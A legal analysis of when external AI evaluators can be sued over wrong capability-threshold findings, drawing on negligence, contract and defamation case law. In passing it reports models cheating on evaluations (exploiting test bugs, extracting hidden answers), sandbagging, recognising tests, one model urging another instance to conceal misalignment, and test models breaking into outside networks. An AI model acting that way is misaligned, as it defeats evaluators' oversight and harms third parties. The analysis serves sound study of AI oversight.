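# Legal liability of external evaluators who rule on AI capability thresholds

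## What external evaluators decide and whom a wrong finding can harm

An external evaluator is a person or body outside an AI developer that tests the developer's model or reviews its claims about safety. Much of this work concerns capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability, for example in cyberattack or biology, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. A wrongful crossing is a mistaken finding that a model has crossed a threshold. It mostly harms the developer, which delays a product unnecessarily. A wrongful clearance is a mistaken finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, or is safe enough to release, and it can lead to injuries to people who have never heard of the evaluator. Liability law determines which of these parties, if any, can recover damages from the evaluator.

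Many thresholds come from developers' own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure in its report on third-party assessments. The developer's staff test whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Crossing a threshold therefore does not by itself rule out further training or release. It adds work and delay, and how much depends partly on what the developer chooses to do next.

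### Who does the evaluating

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers measure use. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a US defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. The UK government runs the AI Security Institute (AISI) inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US government runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Claims against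 either institute are subject to rules on suing governments that do not apply to claims against METR or Booz Allen.

Private evaluators generally work under an agreement with the company they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, sees a conflict of interest in this. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she describes evaluators who feel they must be careful if they want the company to let them back in. The arrangement also means that the developer is usually the only potential claimant who has a contract with the evaluator, so anyone else would need another legal ground to sue.

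### Measurements, opinions and determinations

An evaluator's "ruling" on a capability threshold may be a measurement, an opinion on whether something is adequate, or a determination that binds the developer. The legal risk differs for each.

A measurement is a statement that others can check, such as "the model completed 14 of 40 intrusion tasks under these settings". The Frontier Model Forum describes replication testing, in which an outside assessor reruns the developer's tests, and lists faulty implementation, biased scoring and sensitivity to small changes in a prompt as common problems. It also notes that frontier models do not give the same output every time. Two careful testers can therefore get different numbers, and a discrepancy alone does not prove that either was careless. A measurement also applies only to the settings used. "14 of 40" can be accurate for a model that would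 have completed 30 tasks with better prompting, so an evaluator who reports only the number and its settings makes a narrower claim than one who writes "this model is below the threshold".

An evaluator may also give an opinion on whether a developer's evidence is adequate. METR (2026) did so when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had issued in February. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used, among other things. Reasonable experts can disagree about such an opinion, so a claimant will find it harder to prove false than a number. But calling a finding an opinion does not fully protect the evaluator. Courts can hold a professional liable for advice given without reasonable care, and an opinion often contains factual claims, such as that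 the evaluator looked at the evidence it cites.

Some risks leave a great deal of room for disagreement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also says that companies do not make structured claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. If she is right, a claimant complaining of a wrong opinion on loss of control would struggle to say what the right one was. Cyber test results are less open to dispute, since a simulated intrusion succeeds or fails, though applying them to real attacks still calls for judgement.

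A determination changes what the developer may do. An investment agreement could, for example, forbid release until a named evaluator certifies that the model is below a threshold. A statute can have the same effect. EU law requires makers of some products to get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to check products before sale. A determination can cause loss directly, because the developer cannot lawfully disregard it. After a measurement or an opinion, the developer still decides what to do, and the evaluator can point to that decision as a cause of any loss. California's new law on independent verification organizations and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, bear on how far evaluators acquire a formal role of this kind.

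Liability also depends on how the evaluator expected others to use the finding. The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the group's early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and of Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. They took place under non-disclosure agreements, the testers lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs, and nobody formally expected the results to inform deployment. An evaluator in that position has a good defense against anyone who claims to have relied on its findings, though that defense has become harder to make.

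### Terms of access in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal duty and was described as "morally binding". The companies committed to four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the external evaluator assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and the accord names no common auditor or single test method.

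That task is to give an opinion on adequacy. The accord gives the evaluator no power to stop a release, and a member of the public could hardly sue to enforce the accord. However, it says that the board committee is to receive the evaluator's report and see that the company fixes the problems. A defendant who knows exactly who will read a report, and why, is in a weaker legal position than one whose words reached the claimant by chance.

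Two weeks later, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like that of its employees. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that the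 team works under binding agreements and apart from METR's other staff.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where it conducts a narrow review and needs approval before it publishes. The announcements do not discuss how this affects liability. Suppose SecureBio found a danger and Anthropic refused to let it publish the finding. A third party who was later harmed would have no published clearance to challenge, and would have to argue that SecureBio should have warned people even though its contract forbade it.

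METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and a claimant would cite this to show reliance on METR's word. METR would reply that it had told readers about both the gaps and the uncertainty, and that nobody could reasonably treat such a hedged statement as a guarantee. METR's argument seems stronger, at least against a claimant who had the whole document.

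OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. He quotes an unusual clause from Apollo's account that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. An attestation gives the evaluator some protection, because if the attested fact turns out to be false, a signed record shows that the error began with the developer.

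### Contract, negligence and kinds of loss

A claim against an evaluator will usually rest on contract or tort. A developer suing in contract must show that the evaluator broke a promise, such as a promise to score the tests by an agreed method, and that the breach caused a loss. With some exceptions, people who are not parties to a contract cannot sue on it.

Tort is the law of civil wrongs that do not depend on an agreement, and the most important here is negligence. The claimant has to prove every one of its elements, in each case as more likely than not:

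- The evaluator owed the claimant a duty of care, that is, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards that person.
- The evaluator fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and diligence that the law demands of someone in its position.
- The lapse caused the harm, and the connection was close enough for a court to hold the evaluator responsible.
- The claimant suffered a kind of damage for which negligence law gives compensation.

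Error is not an element of negligence, so an evaluator who takes care but misses a capability is not liable in negligence. A careless evaluator who reaches the right finding by luck is not liable either.

The last element matters more than it appears to, because courts allow claims for physical harm (injury to a person or damage to property) more readily than claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. If a hospital failure injures a patient who then cannot work, the patient can claim lost wages because they follow from the injury. A laundry that loses a week's trade because the same hospital has closed its wards has suffered pure economic loss, and in most US states and in England it will generally recover nothing in negligence. The usual justification is that one accident can cost thousands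 of businesses money, so liability would have no natural limit.

The exception that matters most for evaluators is negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that harms someone who relies on it. Rules on purely financial loss differ among EU countries. The basic negligence provision in Germany's civil code protects a list of interests, including life, health and property, that leaves out purely financial ones. The French code has a general clause without that exclusion, so the laundry would start from a better position in France than in Germany, though it would still have to prove fault and causation.

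### Two invented cases

The following two cases are hypothetical. In both, an evaluator with $20 million in assets charges a developer $400,000 to test a model against a cyber threshold.

In the delay case, a scoring error counts failed intrusions as successes, so the evaluator wrongly reports that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer postpones release by 90 days and claims $300 million in lost profit, which is 750 times the evaluator's fee and 15 times its total assets. Larger evaluators could face the same problem. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which would cover less than a quarter of the claim. The developer's loss is purely economic, but the developer can sue under its contract with the evaluator.

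In the hospital case, the evaluator misses a dangerous capability, and the developer releases the model without extra safeguards. A criminal then uses the model to disable a hospital network, injuring patients and costing businesses money. Courts take physical injury most seriously, but the patients never dealt with the evaluator and probably never saw its report. The businesses had no dealings with the evaluator either, and courts are slowest to compensate purely financial losses like theirs. The hospital's claim falls between these two, since lawyers can argue over whether disabled software and corrupted records count as damaged property. If patients sue the developer, it may also seek to make the evaluator pay part of the damages.

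The delay case is simpler than real disputes because it involves a scoring error. Real disputes may depend on whether the evaluator tried hard enough to draw out a capability, or whether its tasks resembled real attacks. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how much a model's responses vary from prompt to prompt. The hospital case could depend entirely on that omission.

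### Damage done during a test

In both invented cases, the harm happens because somebody believed a statement. An evaluator can also cause harm without stating anything, if a model under test gets into computers outside the test. In 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, as Jefferson Public Radio reports. That year, models under test also entered outside companies' systems in incidents at Irregular, a firm that tests models for security risks.

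A company harmed by a test would complain about how the testers ran it rather than about the score. The complaint would cover whether they isolated the model from the internet, what permissions they gave it, and how quickly somebody noticed the problem. The company would not have to show that it relied on a report, which is one of the main obstacles in the hospital case. It would still have to identify the right defendant. The place where a test ran does not settle who was at fault, because one firm may have built the test environment while another supplied the model or controlled the network. Computer intrusion statutes may also apply, although many of them depend on what a person knew or intended.

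The accuracy of the finding is no defence to such a claim. If a model breaks into a third party's network during a cyber test, the break-in is good evidence that the model belongs above the threshold, but the evaluator may still owe the third party compensation even if it correctly reports that the model crossed the threshold.

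## What counts as a negligent evaluation

Courts decide whether an evaluator met the standard of care by what it knew or should have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), disinfectant had seeped through invisible cracks into glass ampoules of anaesthetic, which paralysed two patients in 1947. The English Court of Appeal found no negligence, because a competent hospital at that date would not have known of the danger. The same reasoning protects an evaluator if somebody discovers, a year after the test, a prompting technique that doubles the model's score, but not if the evaluator ignored a technique that competitors already used.

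### How courts set the standard

Courts start from the skill and knowledge that members of a profession normally have, so customary practice is strong evidence of what care requires. Outside medicine, US courts rarely treat it as conclusive. The leading authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radio receivers missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not supply receivers either, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible because receivers were cheap and available and a whole trade can fall behind what prudence requires. The case concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts apply its reasoning to negligence generally.

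Hand later expressed the comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. If another round of testing would cost $40,000, a tenth of the fee in the two invented cases, and cut the chance of a $100 million loss by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving is $100,000, so the evaluator should run the tests. Nobody could estimate these quantities well for an AI model, and courts seldom do the arithmetic. But the formula explains why a claimant will look first for a cheap check that the evaluator skipped.

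English law gives professional opinion more weight than US law does. *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) concerned a patient who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctor had not given him a relaxant drug, a precaution on which doctors disagreed. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors reject it. Courts have since applied this test to other professions. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis, though judges rarely find that it does not. An evaluator whose method is disputed may therefore be safer in England than in the US, provided a responsible body of opinion supports that method. A handful of organisations that each use their own methods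 may not count as such a body.

Expert witnesses usually tell the court what a competent professional would have done. A US claimant generally needs an expert unless the lapse is obvious to a layperson. A jury could probably see without help that an evaluator was wrong to count a failed intrusion as a success, but it would need an expert to decide whether the evaluator tried enough prompts. Federal judges also exclude expert opinions that do not rest on reliable methods. That makes a claim about loss of control harder to prove if Cotra is right that the field has no settled methods. Many of the people qualified to testify work for evaluators or developers, so the other side will question their independence.

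Breaking a statute can also help prove negligence. California presumes negligence if the defendant broke a statute designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect a class of people that includes the victim, and the breach caused death or injury to a person or property. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. In Illinois, breach of a safety statute is prima facie evidence of negligence, which can support a finding of negligence but does not compel one. English courts may treat a breach as evidence of carelessness, though a separate claim for breach of statutory duty depends on whether Parliament intended to allow it. The breach must still be connected to the harm. An evaluator's breach of a rule on staff independence, for example, would not by itself explain why its software misread a score.

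### Why a careful evaluator can be wrong

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. It includes trying different prompts, giving the model tools and repeated attempts, and removing safeguards that make it refuse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning text and a guide to setting up its Codex harness, the software through which the model uses tools. An evaluator with only the public version may be unable to tell whether the model is refusing or lacks the ability.

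No amount of elicitation can prove that a model has no undiscovered capabilities, so the evaluator needs a reason for stopping that it can defend later. A good reason is that further prompts and attempts had stopped raising the score. Running out of budget is a weaker reason, but it may still be acceptable if the evaluator discloses it in the report and draws a correspondingly narrow conclusion. Similarly, if the developer refuses to supply an unrestricted model, the evaluator can report the refusal or decline the work, but it has much less excuse if it never asked for one.

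Models can also underperform deliberately, or behave differently because they recognise a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that such behaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to detect, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. METR thought a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not check for this, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

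A court could hardly demand a check that nobody can perform, but it could ask whether an evaluator with access to the model's reasoning read it, since this takes little effort compared with the test itself. If the reasoning shows the model discussing whether to fail on purpose, an evaluator who reports the low score without mentioning this is probably negligent. Looking for such signs and finding none is probably not negligent, even if the model was holding back.

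Scoring errors are easier for a court to judge. Competent testers run their scoring software on answers they already know to be right or wrong, and read a sample of the results by hand. But some scoring problems involve a judgment about what should count as success, and METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on one such judgment.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's ability on software tasks as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had evaluated on its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and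 on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR counts cheating attempts as failures in its standard method, but it also published results from two alternatives. The last column below compares the estimates with a hypothetical threshold of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Invented 24-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
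| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not crossed |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Crossed |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Crossed |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR's standard method cannot establish with confidence that the model is below 24 hours, because its interval extends to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts gives an estimate above the threshold, but the interval starts well below it. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

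Earlier results were less ambiguous. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, METR gave a point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That whole range is far below 24 hours, so it would have been reasonable to report only "not crossed". Reporting only that for GPT-5.6 Sol would have concealed how ambiguous its result was.

OpenAI's actual threshold is not defined in the hours that METR measures. METR had to consider whether the model met the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and concluded that it did not. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. A critic could fairly say that METR should have called the question undetermined, since its own measurement had failed and some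 of the remaining evidence came from the company under review. But this would make a weak negligence claim, because METR disclosed the failed measurement and explained why it reached a view anyway, so a reader could discount that view.

How an evaluator should score cheating depends on what the threshold is for. In a test of AI research ability, it makes sense to count a copied answer as a failure, because copying does not show that the model could have produced the answer. But if the test is for cyberattack ability, breaking into the test environment may be the skill in question, and counting it as a failure could hide the danger. An evaluator who carries a scoring rule over from one kind of test to the other without considering this difference is open to criticism, even if the rule is customary.

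Either choice is defensible with enough disclosure. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results and explain why it suits the threshold. It should also report the results under the alternative rules, with their intervals, and the number of tasks the choice affects. If those results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the evaluator should either call the result undetermined or identify the other evidence that decided it, as METR did. The developer can then treat an undetermined result as a crossing. An evaluator that tries several rules and publishes only the answer its client prefers has no such defence, and may face more serious allegations than negligence.

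Disclosing uncertainty is part of doing the work properly, whereas a disclaimer is meant to limit liability whatever the quality of the work. The disclosure has to be specific. Readers would not have learned from "results may vary" that GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended on the treatment of cheating.

### Written standards a court could use

With so little settled custom, claimants will look for written standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly assess the properties of a particular system. At higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine more of the organisation, until at AAL-4 they can rule out materially significant deception by the company. The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak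 of current practice and recommends it as a baseline. Its near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2, which uses more non-public information and relies less on company statements. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

These levels fit *The T.J. Hooper* rather well. A claimant cannot reasonably argue that an evaluator should have delivered AAL-4 in 2026, because nobody could. AAL-2 is a closer match for the radio receiver in that case, which was available but not yet customary. A claimant's lawyer would point out that the paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The evaluator would answer that contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim, that the paper calls AAL-2 a goal, and that only the developer can grant the access it needs. I expect that answer to succeed for now, unless the evaluator claimed a higher level of assurance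 than it delivered.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to come with explicit assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions fail, because a model or its surrounding software can change within days. An evaluator that dates its report and identifies the version it tested has some protection if the developer later releases a different version.

California has put some of these expectations into law. AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires registered AI auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". That qualification leaves the hardest question to the courts, but other duties are more definite:

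- The auditor must have no interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself. It may not audit work that it materially designed for the same client.
- The report must state the scope, the results and their basis, and the audit's limitations, including material gaps in evidence or access. The auditor must sign a statement that it followed the act.
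- The auditor must keep the report and the documentation behind its results for at least ten years.

Registration also requires the auditor to file a standard operating procedure, which the state will publish with any trade secrets redacted. A claimant could then compare what the auditor did with the procedure it filed.

The act sets a deadline of 1 January 2029 for the registry and, from that day, bans unregistered people from conducting covered audits. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the registry deadline up to 1 December 2027 but does not mention the ban. A summary on Mondaq gives the registry date as 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December in another. The order's May deadline is for the criteria for independent verification organizations. These come under a separate law, SB 813, which has its own rule on audits as evidence.

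AB 1405 may not cover much threshold testing. It applies to audits of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework California requires could qualify, but running a set of cyber tasks on a model probably does not. Where the act does not apply, a claimant could still cite its rules on limitations and records as evidence of good practice, but would not benefit from the presumption of negligence that follows from breach of a statute.

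Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. Auditing standards cover planning, evidence and documentation in detail, but not how to elicit a model's cyber abilities. An auditor could also correctly conclude that a developer ran every test its framework describes, even though those tests missed a dangerous capability.

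James and Chase Malackowski note in The Korea Times that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. They run an AI assurance company and so have an interest in the creation of such a profession, but their description is accurate. An Illinois court therefore could not look to a professional body's rulings on what competent auditors do.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded final passage, creates no private right to sue for violations but preserves duties and remedies under other law, so an ordinary negligence claim would remain possible. It also lets developers stop auditors from taking notes or keeping copies. An auditor who accepts such limits may later struggle to prove that it was careful, or to satisfy California's ten-year rule if the same audit falls under both laws. The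 auditor would be wise to have the developer agree to preserve the evidence and produce it in a dispute.

### The two invented cases

In the delay case, the evaluator's software counted failed intrusions as successes. If reading a dozen of the supposed successes would have exposed the error, the evaluator was probably negligent, since the check would have taken a few hours and the developer lost $300 million. A custom of trusting the software probably would not excuse the evaluator. The outcome could differ if the model had reached its target through an unintended hole in the test environment and the evaluator had counted this as a success under a rule stated in advance. The developer would then be challenging a choice it knew about, and would need an expert to say that no competent evaluator would have made it. The contract might also promise a particular scoring method, in which case there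 would be no need to decide whether the evaluator took enough care.

The hospital case depends on how the evaluator missed the capability. Suppose it tested only the public version of the model, tried each task once with one prompt, and reported that the model was below the threshold. The evaluator could cite Syphard's observation that many evaluations do not measure variation between prompts, but *The T.J. Hooper* is a strong answer to that defence if repeating the tests would have cost little. In England, the patients would have to show either that no responsible body of evaluators would have worked this way or that the practice did not withstand logical analysis.

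Suppose instead that the evaluator used an unrestricted model, varied its prompts, read the reasoning text and listed the kinds of attack it had not tested, but the model concealed its ability in a way that no available method could detect. The finding is still wrong and the patients suffer the same injuries. However, the evaluator has met the standard of care, so a negligence claim against it should fail.

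## Claims by a developer over a wrong finding that a threshold was crossed

In the delay case, the developer's chance of recovering $300 million for its 90 lost days depends mostly on whether it hired the evaluator. If it did, it can sue for breach of contract, although a US court may require proof of something close to dishonesty if the contract was for a published opinion. If the evaluator published on its own initiative, the developer has to rely mainly on torts that protect reputation and trade. In the US, it would then usually have to prove that the evaluator knew the finding was false or seriously doubted it.

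The developer has six possible claims. English lawyers call trade libel "malicious falsehood", and US courts also call it product disparagement or injurious falsehood.

| Claim | What the developer must prove | Weakest element |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A promise, a breach, and a resulting loss of a kind the parties could foresee | A specific promise about testing or scoring |
| Professional negligence | A duty of care, a lapse from the standard of care, causation and damage | A duty to prevent purely financial loss |
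| Negligent misrepresentation | Carelessly false information, supplied to guide the developer's business, and justified reliance that caused loss | Justified reliance |
| Defamation | A false and discreditable statement about the developer, made to someone else with the required degree of fault | Fault, and often whether the statement discredits the developer at all |
| Trade libel | A false and damaging statement about the product, made to others with malice, and financial loss | Malice |
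| Interference with business relations | A contract or likely deal, and intentional, improper interference that caused loss | Impropriety |

### An evaluator the developer hired

The developer's simplest claim is that the evaluator broke a specific written promise. If the contract counts an intrusion only when the model retrieves a planted file, and the evaluator counted runs that retrieved nothing, it broke the contract however careful it was. If the contract requires only that the evaluator assess the model and report, the developer must rely on the promise of reasonable skill that the law implies in many contracts for services. English law implies it by statute, and the developer can recover ordinary contract damages for a breach. Many US states recognise a similar duty, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech can be an obstacle to the claim there.

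The main authority is *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc.* (2007), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Compuware, a software company, paid Moody's $225,000 to rate its ability to repay a $900 million credit facility. In 2002 Moody's cut the rating by two levels, to junk, partly because Compuware had fallen out with IBM, a vital business partner. Compuware alleged that Moody's had done the work incompetently and sued to recover its fees. The court held that even this contract claim required proof of "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Compuware lost because it had no such proof.

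The majority gave three reasons. The contract was solely for the publication of an opinion, the claim rested on an implied duty of care and so amounted to negligence, and the harm was to Compuware's reputation. The majority added that the rule would not apply to a breach of an express term. A federal court in California had taken the same approach in *County of Orange v. McGraw Hill Companies, Inc* (1999), where the county sued the rating agency Standard & Poor's. According to FindLaw's *Independent Role of Rating Agencies Affirmed*, the county dropped its claim for more than $2 billion a few months later.

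The developer in the delay case has a stronger case than Compuware had, because it complains of lost time rather than lost reputation and may be able to point to an agreed scoring method. Its evaluator may also have promised to report privately rather than publish. METR, which takes no fee for its risk assessments and publishes its conclusions, could invoke *Compuware* more plausibly than a contractor that sends a score to a client. Courts outside the Sixth Circuit do not have to follow the decision, and the First Amendment does not apply in English courts.

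A negligence claim usually adds little to a contract claim in the US. Many states limit the parties to a contract to claims under that contract when their losses are purely financial. Some make exceptions for claims against professionals, but AI evaluators have no common licence or training, so a court might not treat them as professionals. English law allows negligence claims between contracting parties more readily. In *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1994), the House of Lords allowed investors at the Lloyd's insurance market to sue their managing agents in negligence even where they also had a contract with them.

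Negligent misrepresentation fits the facts better, because the developer relied on false information that the evaluator supplied for that purpose. The evaluator would reply that the developer owned the model and could have read the test transcripts. The developer's reliance may still be reasonable, since companies hire outside testers to avoid trusting their own staff's judgment. It becomes harder to defend if the developer's engineers doubted the score and said nothing.

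### An evaluator that published on its own initiative

Without a contract, most of these claims fail. Courts are reluctant to impose a duty of care on people who publish criticism, partly because claimants could then use negligence to avoid the limits on defamation claims. The developer will also struggle to show that it relied on a report it publicly called wrong.

Defamation law fits poorly because the report is about a model. Writing that a model can break into corporate networks does not accuse its developer of wrongdoing, and some customers might see the capability as a strength. Defamation fits better if the report implies that the developer hid the capability or lied about its own tests. In England, a company must also show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss.

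The developer's natural claim is trade libel, which covers statements about products, but it requires proof of malice. US courts also generally require proof of specific losses, such as named customers who cancelled. English law relaxes the requirement to prove losses for written statements likely to cause financial damage, but the developer must still show that the evaluator was dishonest or had an improper motive.

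The Tenth Circuit rejected claims of this kind against a rating agency in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* (1999). A Colorado school district had hired two other agencies to rate its bonds. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's published an unsolicited article that gave the district's debt a "negative outlook". Buyers cancelled orders, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate, which it said cost it $769,000. The district alleged that Moody's was punishing it for choosing competitors.

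The court dismissed the claim for injurious falsehood because the article neither stated nor implied anything provably false. It also dismissed the interference claims, holding that a retaliatory motive does not make a protected opinion improper. The district tried to add antitrust claims, but these failed because they rested on the article alone. On this reasoning, an evaluator that publishes a harsh opinion after a developer refuses it access is not liable merely because it was annoyed.

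English law reaches a similar result under different rules. Under *OBG v Allan* (2007), a defendant who induces a breach of contract must know that it is doing so, and the tort of causing loss by unlawful means requires unlawful conduct towards a third party. An honest report would seldom meet either test. German courts also give product testers considerable latitude. In a 1975 case about ski bindings, the Federal Court of Justice held that a tester may publish unfavourable ratings if its work is neutral, competent and genuinely aimed at objectivity. The German rule would protect a careful evaluator better than one that used unchecked scoring software.

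### Fact or opinion

The wording of a threshold determines whether the statement "this model crossed the threshold" can be proved true or false. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt everything labelled "opinion" from defamation law. It asked whether a statement on a matter of public concern asserts or implies something that evidence could prove false. A newspaper column met this test by implying that a wrestling coach had lied under oath, because a court could compare his testimony with the facts.

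In *Jefferson County*, the Tenth Circuit distinguished creditworthiness from a broadcaster's claim that a product "didn't work". Another court had held that claim to be provable because people can test what a product does, but the Tenth Circuit thought two analysts could have the same accurate information about creditworthiness and weigh it differently. It also warned that Moody's sells opinions much as a lawyer sells an opinion on who owns a property, and that calling a statement an opinion should not protect it if it has materially false components.

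If the threshold is "completes at least 10 of 40 intrusion tasks", the evaluator can count whether the model crossed it, and the finding is a statement of fact that can be proved true or false. If the threshold is "could give meaningful help to an attacker on critical infrastructure", the finding is a judgment and looks more like a credit rating. But an evaluator who supports that judgment with a false count does not get full protection for it as an opinion, because the judgment rests partly on the count.

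Scientific findings are harder to classify, since they are testable in principle but often remain in dispute for years. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013). ONY made a lung treatment for premature babies and sued over a journal article that compared the treatment unfavourably with a competitor's. The competitor had sponsored the study. Bexis (2013) notes that the authors disclosed the sponsorship and discussed scientific objections to their work.

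The court dismissed the suit. It accepted that contested scientific hypotheses are verifiable in principle, but considered them closer to opinion for First Amendment purposes, as Insurance Journal's *Court Grants Scientific Article Authors, Publishers Broad Protection* (2013) reports. The court also allowed the competitor to circulate excerpts that did not mislead readers about the article's conclusions. CCBJ's *Second Circuit Holds Controverted Scientific Article Is Non-Actionable Opinion* summarises the conditions: the dispute must be legitimate, the authors must disclose their method, and the data must be free of fraud and accurately described.

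In *Pacira Biosciences Inc v. American Society of Anesthesiologists Inc* (2023), the Third Circuit extended this approach to a trade libel claim. Pacira, which earned almost all its revenue from the painkiller Exparel, sued over three articles that found the drug "not superior" or inferior to standard drugs. Reason's *Third Circuit Rejects Pacira Biosciences' Trade Libel Claim* describes the court's test, which considers the content, verifiability and context of the statements. The court held that they were opinions. The articles presented their conclusions as tentative, and according to Pacira BioSciences itself (2023), the court thought the journal's specialist readers were best placed to accept or reject them.

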